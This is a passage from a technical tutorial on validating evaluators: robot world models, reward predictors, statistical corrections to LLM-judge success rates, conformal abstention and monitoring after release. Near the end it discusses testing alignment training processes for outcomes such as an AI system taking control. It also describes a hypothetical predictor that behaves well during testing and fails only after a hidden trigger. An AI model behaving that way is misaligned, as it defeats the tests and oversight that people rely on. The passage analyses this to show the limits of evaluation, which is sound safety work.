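|---|---|---|
| World models | One, built by the researchers | Seven existing ones |
| Policies | Six from a public ranking | Five, including three versions of one policy |
| Tasks | Real-robot sessions, pooled into one success rate per policy | 20 simulated tasks, analysed separately |
| Source of actions | Actions from the real sessions | The policy's reactions to generated images |
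| Last stage of training | Altered actions that often lead to failure | Expert demonstrations |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Two models, with an expert settling disagreements |

Replaying recorded actions in a world model is probably an easier test than running the policy in a closed loop with the model. A robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again, so the recorded actions can reveal that the first grasp failed. Because the actions are already fixed, the world model's mistakes also can't change what the robot does next.

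Pooling tasks can also hide errors. If a world model overstates a policy's success by 20 points on one task and understates it by 20 on another, the pooled rate is correct, but WorldFailBench would count both errors.

HF-WM was also trained differently. It first learned from about 45,000 recordings of Franka robot arms and 83,000 of human hands. Tu and colleagues then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early. They had no real videos of the results, so they rewarded HF-WM for generating videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. This reduced its action error on failed attempts from 0.376 to 0.336 and barely changed it on successful ones. They report the 0.983 correlation only for the finished model, so we can't tell how much the reward training contributed to it.

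The choice of policies probably explains less of the shortfall. Three of the five policies in WorldFailBench might be hard to rank because they are versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data. But two runs of the physics simulator agreed at 0.942, so the differences between policies were large enough to reproduce. The judge is also unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, because people accepted 97% of the verdicts they checked on videos where the two judging models agreed.

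No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. Running HF-WM in a closed loop on the WorldFailBench tasks would help, as would testing the seven existing world models by replay on the RoboArena sessions.

### When the failure is real but the cause is wrong

A success rate does not distinguish between types of failure. Suppose the real robot drops a cloth, while the robot in the world model's generated video reaches for the wrong object. Both attempts count as failures, so the world model's success rate is correct, but an engineer who watched the video would try to fix the wrong part of the policy.

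Zhang and colleagues had experts label every failed attempt as a planning failure (choosing the wrong object, goal or order of steps) or an execution failure (carrying out a sensible step badly). The world models' rates of these two kinds of failure were off by 16 to 34 points on average, compared with 6 points between two runs of the physics simulator.

The experts also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. Under the FastWAM policy, the robot failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts in the physics simulator, and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6% and 46%. Engineers who relied on those videos would have worked on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping the small one.

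World models also failed to predict that small changes in a scene would make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which moving, turning or resizing an object had changed the success rate by at least 30 percentage points, then remeasured the true rates with fresh attempts. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

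For each type of change, the best world model identified the less reliable scene in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. The predicted change was too small in 400 of 420 comparisons. This is partly because the pairs were chosen for their large changes, and even a world model that responded at random would understate most of those. On LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks, no world model identified the less reliable scene more than 18% of the time. Some predicted total failure in both scenes, which the scoring rule counts as a mistake.

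On a real humanoid robot, a world model called A2World had a correlation for kinds of failure of 0.51 when the robot swept up rubbish and −0.21 when it collected clothes. Each figure comes from only four versions of a policy, so chance could easily produce a difference this large.

### What makes a world model a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues looked for features that good evaluators share. They collected 324,000 generated video segments from entries to a public contest and joined them into complete attempts. People rated these attempts on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier. The researchers then checked which automatic measures of video quality predicted an entry's average rating.

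Keeping objects recognisable from one frame to the next was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.88, followed by plausible perspective at 0.86. A steady background had a correlation of −0.45, because a world model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still image scores perfectly on this measure. A language model's rating of whether objects interacted realistically was also a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.11.

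They also recommend testing world models over long videos. The table shows a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better.

| World model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | 143 | 419 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 236 | 261 |
| Wan 2.1 | 220 | 317 |
| Wan 2.1 with memory | 41 | 122 |

SVD starts with the second-best score and ends with the worst, so a short test would give a misleading ranking. The version of Wan with memory always keeps the first image, along with information from recent and older parts of the video. It scores by far the best throughout, although its score still gets three times worse. Much of its advantage appears in the first eight seconds, when there is little to remember, so the two versions of Wan may also differ in ways other than memory.

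The way a world model receives the robot's actions also affects how accurately it generates the robot's motion. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The score was 0.158 without any information about actions, and only 0.162 when the actions were supplied through the network's attention layers. It rose to 0.353 when the planned movements were drawn as images that line up with the video frames.

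Ma and colleagues' advice on training data has weaker support. They recommend adding general videos of physical events to robot recordings, because this raised an average of seven quality measures to 0.614. The largest gain was in the stability of pixel colours, which they had found to be negatively correlated with people's ratings. Adding the videos slightly lowered the average of the other six measures, from 0.619 to 0.612. Their final comparison of world models uses these same six measures.

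The world model GigaWorld-1 combines these recommendations. Its reported 14.9% improvement over a strong competitor is in the average of those six video measures, so it does not show how much better the model predicts success. In a separate closed-loop test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three contest entries, which often overstated success.

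### Reward predictors on new instructions, tasks and hardware

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward-predicting network to score a robot's progress from two camera images and a written goal, without generated video. The training data came from 24 simulated tasks in which a program calculated the true reward from the exact positions of the objects. The network learned to give the higher score to whichever of two moments had the higher true reward.

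Krack and colleagues tested three kinds of change:

- **Reworded instructions.** The share of pairs in the right order fell by only 0.002. Training had already included several wordings of each goal.
- **A new task.** The network had learned to score opening a drawer and now had to score closing one. The share of pairs in the right order fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to guessing.
- **Real hardware.** The network had learned a cube-lifting task in simulation and then scored recordings of a real arm. The scores looked sensible, but no true rewards were available for the real arm, so nobody could calculate a gap.

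Some of the fall on the new task may reflect a different reward rule, which is a concept shift, rather than a failure to recognise a closing drawer. The true reward for closing a drawer is close to all-or-nothing, while the network gives partial credit for progress. Krack and colleagues also measured Kendall's tau, which is 1 when all moments within an attempt are in the right order and 0 when the order is no better than chance. On expert attempts, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

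The hardware test used only expert attempts. A predictor that raised its score steadily over time would look sensible on those too, so a better test would include failed attempts and have people mark when each one went wrong.

### Rewards that attach to accidental features

Other robots learn their reward function from a person's demonstrations, which may fit several goals equally well. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn to reward packing paintbrushes when the person wanted it to pack art supplies. Demonstrations of keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop may also teach it to avoid laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from electronics.

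Matching new objects to familiar ones by appearance or name can make this worse. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush, and the word "toothbrush" resembles "paintbrush", while modelling clay is unlike a paintbrush in both respects. GIFT instead uses a language model to compare the demonstrations with other possible movements and describe what the person wanted. The model then matches each new object to a training object that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. The original reward function scores the scene as if it contained the matching training objects.

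Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often it identified the movement the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on the two harder ones. The researchers also used the true answers to choose the best possible similarity threshold for the methods based on appearance and names. This only replaced one kind of mistake with another, because no threshold can accept the clay and reject the toothbrush when the toothbrush is more similar to the paintbrush.

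GIFT can fail if the language model describes the goal wrongly. If the person demonstrates only with a paintbrush, "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" both fit, but only the first includes modelling clay. GIFT relies on the language model's common-sense knowledge to choose between them and has no way to abstain when the choice is uncertain. It was also given written descriptions of the objects, so the results do not measure errors in recognising them from camera images. On a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured the clay and, in a task about storing valuables, a phone, but each choice involved only four objects.

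## Deciding whether to trust the evaluator

Whether an evaluator is accurate enough depends on what people do with its verdicts. In the first section's example, the parcel classifier was right on 87% of runs but ranked two robots in the wrong order. It would still have made a good filter, because only about 2% of the runs it accepted were failures.

An evaluator's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures it rejects. The false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity.

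| Use of the verdicts | Error that matters most | What to measure in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Error rates that differ between the systems | Sensitivity and specificity for each system separately |
| Estimating a success rate | False positives and missed successes that do not cancel out | Both rates, or the true outcomes of a random sample |
| Filtering single cases | Failures among the accepted cases | The share of accepted cases that are failures |
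| Training another model | Overrating of unusual answers | The true quality of the answers that training produces |

How well an evaluator filters runs depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs. The evaluator accepts 80 of the successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so 53% of the accepted runs are failures. If the robot succeeded in 900 runs, the same evaluator would accept 720 successes and 10 failures, so 1.4% of the accepted runs would be failures.

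A filter that looks for failures can also give false reassurance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge screening conversational agents that handled transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If it caught 20% of every kind of failure, zero alarms in 1,000 conversations would still limit the true failure rate to about 1.5%. But if it never recognised one kind of failure, that kind could be common and still raise no alarms. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate near zero is uninformative without independent human labels.

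### Correcting a success rate

The first section gave the judged success rate as $q=b+(a-b)p$, where $p$ is the true rate, $a$ the sensitivity and $b$ the false positive rate. Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in the training environment, but 80% and 90% in the test environment. If the robot truly succeeds in 10% of runs there, the evaluator accepts 8% of all runs correctly and 9% wrongly, and so reports 17%. The engineers might correct this with the rates from the training environment:

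$$\frac{0.17-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=13.3\%$$

With the right rates, the answer is $(0.17-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=10\%$.

| True success rate | Reported | Corrected with training-environment rates | Corrected with the right rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 13.3% | 10% |
| 60% | 52% | 52.2% | 60% |

The outdated correction removes about half of the error in the top row and almost none in the bottom row. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that uncorrected success rates are too high when success is rare and too low when it is common. For this evaluator, the error changes direction at a true success rate of 33%.

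The correction allows for label shift, but it fails if the evaluator's sensitivity or specificity changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 pairs, then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. Their listed limitations include the assumption that both rates are constant across the whole set.

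### When two systems change places

Suppose robot A truly succeeds in 20% of runs and robot B in 10%. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 95% for both, but its false positive rate is 5% for A and 20% for B, perhaps because B often drops parcels just short of the step.

| | True success rate | Reported | Corrected with A's rates | Corrected with each robot's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
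| Robot B | 10% | 27.5% | 25% | 10% |

The evaluator ranks B first by 4.5 points. Correcting both results with A's rates increases B's false lead to 5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Two judges marked the answers that two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

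| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Labelled sample combined with verdicts | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the measured rates.

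Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before applying the same correction to both. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the data were consistent with equal values of J, yet correcting both with the same rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

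### Combining a labelled sample with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* produced the last row of the biology table. It starts from a random sample that people have labelled and uses the evaluator's verdicts on many other cases to make the estimate more precise:

1. Label a random sample of cases from the test environment.
2. Run the evaluator on those cases and on a much larger unlabelled set from the same environment.
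3. Adjust the labelled success rate by the difference between the evaluator's acceptance rates on the two sets.

If $\bar y$ is the success rate in the labelled sample and $\bar g$ the share of cases that the evaluator accepts, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar g_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose 21 of 200 labelled runs succeeded, or 10.5%, and the evaluator accepted 36 of the 200, or 18%. On 10,000 unlabelled runs it accepted 17%. The labelled sample apparently contained slightly too many runs that look successful, so the estimate should come down. With $\lambda=0.45$, the estimate is $10.5+0.45\times(17-18)$, or about 10%.

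*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the evaluator is biased. With a suitable $\lambda$, it is also at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. Engineers can estimate the best $\lambda$ from the labelled cases. This value is close to zero for a poor evaluator, so the method then relies almost entirely on the labels.

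For the evaluator with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a true success rate of 10%, the margins of error are:

| Use of the same 200 random labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=0.45$ | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | ±4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.3 points |

If the engineers choose $\lambda$ well, the verdicts help about as much as 90 extra labels would. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the evaluator. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat the labels alone. At 95%, it does so only when the true success rate is between about 6% and 94%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which chatbot's answer is better, and none was accurate enough, though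 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction's one advantage is that its labels can come from a setting where the robot's success rate differs from the target's. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true success rate was 50% and the rate in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. The correction remained unbiased, while the prediction-powered estimate did not. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that prediction-powered inference needs labels from the target itself. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes versions that allow for covariate shift, but they would not help if the right answer for a given input had changed.

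Neither method gives reliable estimates when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, the prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

### What passing many environments proves

Labels from one new environment support a claim about that environment. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for language models. If nobody used the new cases to choose the model, the only uncertainty is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 1,000 labelled cases, the standard inequality behind the paper's result gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one.

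To make a claim about untested environments, engineers need to test the evaluator in a sample of environments. Suppose they define a failure as an error rate above some tolerance, and the evaluator passes in all $n$ environments they test. If it would fail in a share $\varepsilon$ of the environments they sampled from, the chance of $n$ passes is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $n=59$, this is 4.8%. So if the evaluator passes all 59 tests, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 5% of those environments.

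| Environments passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the evaluator fails in none of the environments tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of environments. A 5% limit requires 59 environments if the plan allows no failures and 93 if it allows one. The engineers must choose the plan before they see any results.

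The calculation also requires that the 59 environments be drawn independently from the pool that the claim is about. Fifty-nine versions of one simulator with different lighting would support a claim only about lighting in that simulator.

### Testing the training process

In *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of learning from environments drawn at random. In one example, a road-sign classifier learns from images of Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and must then work in other American states. They prove that efficient learning is possible in several such settings, but only for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. They call generalisation to arbitrary environments "clearly impossible", because no algorithm can recognise a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one.

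Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a short talk, proposes using the same idea to test how developers train AI systems. The object under test is the training program, not any model that it produces:

1. Build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people.
2. Write a program for each environment that decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. The criterion could be unfair treatment, or an AI system taking control.
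3. Run the whole training process from the beginning in each environment, and let the resulting model act there.
4. Count the failures.

If the process passes in enough environments, it will probably pass in the next one from the same distribution. The simulations can run far into the future and include disasters that nobody could risk in reality. For the parcel classifier, engineers would train a new classifier in each of 59 simulated towns and test it on that town's later deliveries. The results would include variation between seeds as well as between towns.

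Kalai wants a distribution of environments from which the real world is a plausible sample, because the real world is what ultimately matters. He argues that a broad range of simulations is safer than a single simulation meant to be realistic, because an error in the single simulation would remove any guarantee. He acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that the simulators may be too strict or too simple. The number of environments is another obstacle, since a 5% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 complete training runs.

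A related argument appears in a forum discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning to imitate a person safely. One participant suggested training a predictor only on synthetic environments, with no access to real data. If the real world were like another draw from the same distribution, the predictor could not distinguish training from use, so it could not behave well in training and then badly in use. Running it in $n$ environments, each for as long as people planned to use it, would reduce the chance of failure to roughly $1/n$.

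Another participant objected that a useful system needs real text or contact with the world, and either could reveal to the system whether its training was over. A predictor that fails at random will eventually fail in a test, but one that fails only after a particular sign, such as the solution to a code-breaking problem that its testers cannot solve, could pass every test. The two came to agree that the difficulty was the assumption that the real world belongs to the same distribution as the training data, but they disagreed about whether that assumption could ever hold for a competitive system.

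The objection also applies to evaluators that cannot recognise a test. If none of the 59 towns has wet steps, a classifier that mistakes reflections for parcels will pass in all of them and then fail on a rainy street.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) develops a similar theory for goals that nobody can state directly. It replaces the environments with a family of *proxies*, each consisting of a loss, a source of examples and a maximum acceptable loss. The theory concerns how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the whole family. As with Kalai's simulations, the guarantee depends on how well the family represents what people want.

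### Letting the evaluator abstain

An evaluator does less damage if it passes doubtful cases to a person. *Conformal prediction* turns an evaluator's confidence into a rule for doing so. The evaluator returns a set of verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability, here at least 90%:

1. Take labelled cases that nobody used for training. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the evaluator gave to the right verdict.
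2. Choose a threshold that covers 90% of these scores, with a small allowance for the new case. With 99 labelled cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, include every verdict whose own score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.6, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 40%. A run with an 80% probability of success gets the single verdict "success". A run with a 55% probability gets both verdicts, and a person decides.

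The 90% guarantee holds if the labelled cases and the new case are interchangeable. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore it with the importance weights $w(x)$ from the previous discussion of missing labels. The threshold becomes the smallest $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)\;\ge\;0.9\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of labelled case $i$. If no $t$ is large enough, the set includes every verdict.

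In the earlier fog example, one foggy image had a weight of 300 and 999 clear images had weights of about 0.7, for a total of 1,000. A new foggy image adds 300. The labelled images then make up only 77% of the total weight, so no threshold reaches 90% and the evaluator abstains, which is sensible when the engineers have labelled only one foggy image.

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the sets for a small group can contain the right verdict much less often than the guaranteed rate. The guarantee also depends on accurate weights.

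Another approach is to abstain when several plausible models disagree. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes a learner that imitates a person and asks that person for help in such cases. Its requests become rarer over time, and events that would have been unlikely under the person's control remain unlikely under the learner's. The proof assumes that one of the learner's candidate models describes the person correctly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a similar result for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes. Over time, the agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions.

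Engineers could apply the same rule to parcel classifiers trained with different seeds. Like error estimates based on agreement, the rule would miss mistakes that all the classifiers share. Whatever rule they use, they should report how many cases the evaluator declines alongside its error on the rest, because people have to judge the declined cases.

In Shen, Gordon and colleagues' tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Kalai notes that most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model always does better to guess than to abstain. He proposes giving partial credit for abstaining and stating the amount in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.7, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 70%.

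### Monitoring after release

An evaluator that passes its tests can still degrade later, when the robots or the streets change. Engineers often watch for changes in the inputs, but Leest and colleagues warn that the size of a change is a poor measure of the harm it does. A fault that empties a whole group of data columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating another column may do substantial damage.

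Continuing to label random samples of cases and tracking the error is more reliable, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If engineers test a new sample every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 93% chance of at least one in a year.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use a method that avoids this. They calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error since release, constructed so that it is very likely to hold at every time $t$ at once. They also calculate an upper bound $U$ on the error in the training environment. The alarm sounds when

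$$L_t>U+\text{tolerance}$$

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This holds for any kind of shift, as long as the loss has fixed limits and the cases are independent.

However, an average error rate since release can be slow to reflect a change. Suppose the parcel classifier's error rate is 4% for 50 weeks and then rises to 29%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 13 weeks to pass 9%, even without sampling error. Engineers can run a second monitor on recent weeks only, as long as they allow for its false alarms too.

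Schirmer and colleagues also offer a version that needs no new labels. It takes the share of cases on which the classifier is uncertain and subtracts the share on which it was uncertain but right in the training environment. If that earlier share was 6% and the classifier is now uncertain about 30% of cases, the estimated error is at least about 24%. This assumes that any increase in the share of cases that are uncertain but right is no larger than the share of confident mistakes. Fog that made the classifier uncertain without making it wrong would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm. Confident mistakes would not trigger an alarm, so some labelling is still necessary.

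### An acceptance procedure

Engineers can combine these measurements into a decision, provided that they fix the rules before seeing the results.

1. **State the use and the tolerance.** For a ranking, the tolerance might be the largest acceptable difference between two systems' false positive rates. For a filter, it might be the share of failures among accepted cases.
2. **Freeze the evaluator.** Choose its settings, threshold and rule for abstaining in separate tuning environments.
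3. **Define the pool of environments and draw from it.** Fix the number in advance. If the evaluator will train another model, include answers from models already optimised against it.
4. **Label a random sample in each environment.** Calculate the quantity from step 1, separately for each system if the verdicts will rank them.
5. **Compare the worst environment with the tolerance.** Allow for sampling error. If it fails, reject the evaluator or exclude that kind of environment from its use.
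6. **Compare the next-environment interval with the tolerance.** If its upper end is too high, use the evaluator only where it has passed, and label a new sample before using it anywhere else.
7. **Monitor it after release, with the same tolerance.**

Suppose the engineers will accept an error rate of up to 15%, and an improved parcel classifier errs on 6%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 12% of cases in five new simulators. With 1,000 labelled cases in each, the worst result is accurate to within about 2 points, which puts it at no more than about 14%, so the classifier passes step 5. The average is 9%, but the 95% interval for the error rate in the next simulator reaches 16.8%, so the classifier fails step 6. The engineers can use it in the five simulators they tested, but not in a sixth without labelling cases from it first.

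If the engineers had planned for fifteen simulators and found the same average and spread, the interval would have ended just below 15% and the classifier would have passed. That result would depend on the errors following a bell curve. Without that assumption, fifteen passes show only that the classifier would fail in fewer than 18% of such simulators. Adding simulators one at a time until the classifier passes would make it more likely to pass by luck, so after a failure the engineers should start again with a new set.

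Even if the classifier passed, the result would apply only to simulators from the same pool. Before relying on it on a real street, people would have to inspect a random sample of doorsteps there and hold the classifier to the same 15% threshold.
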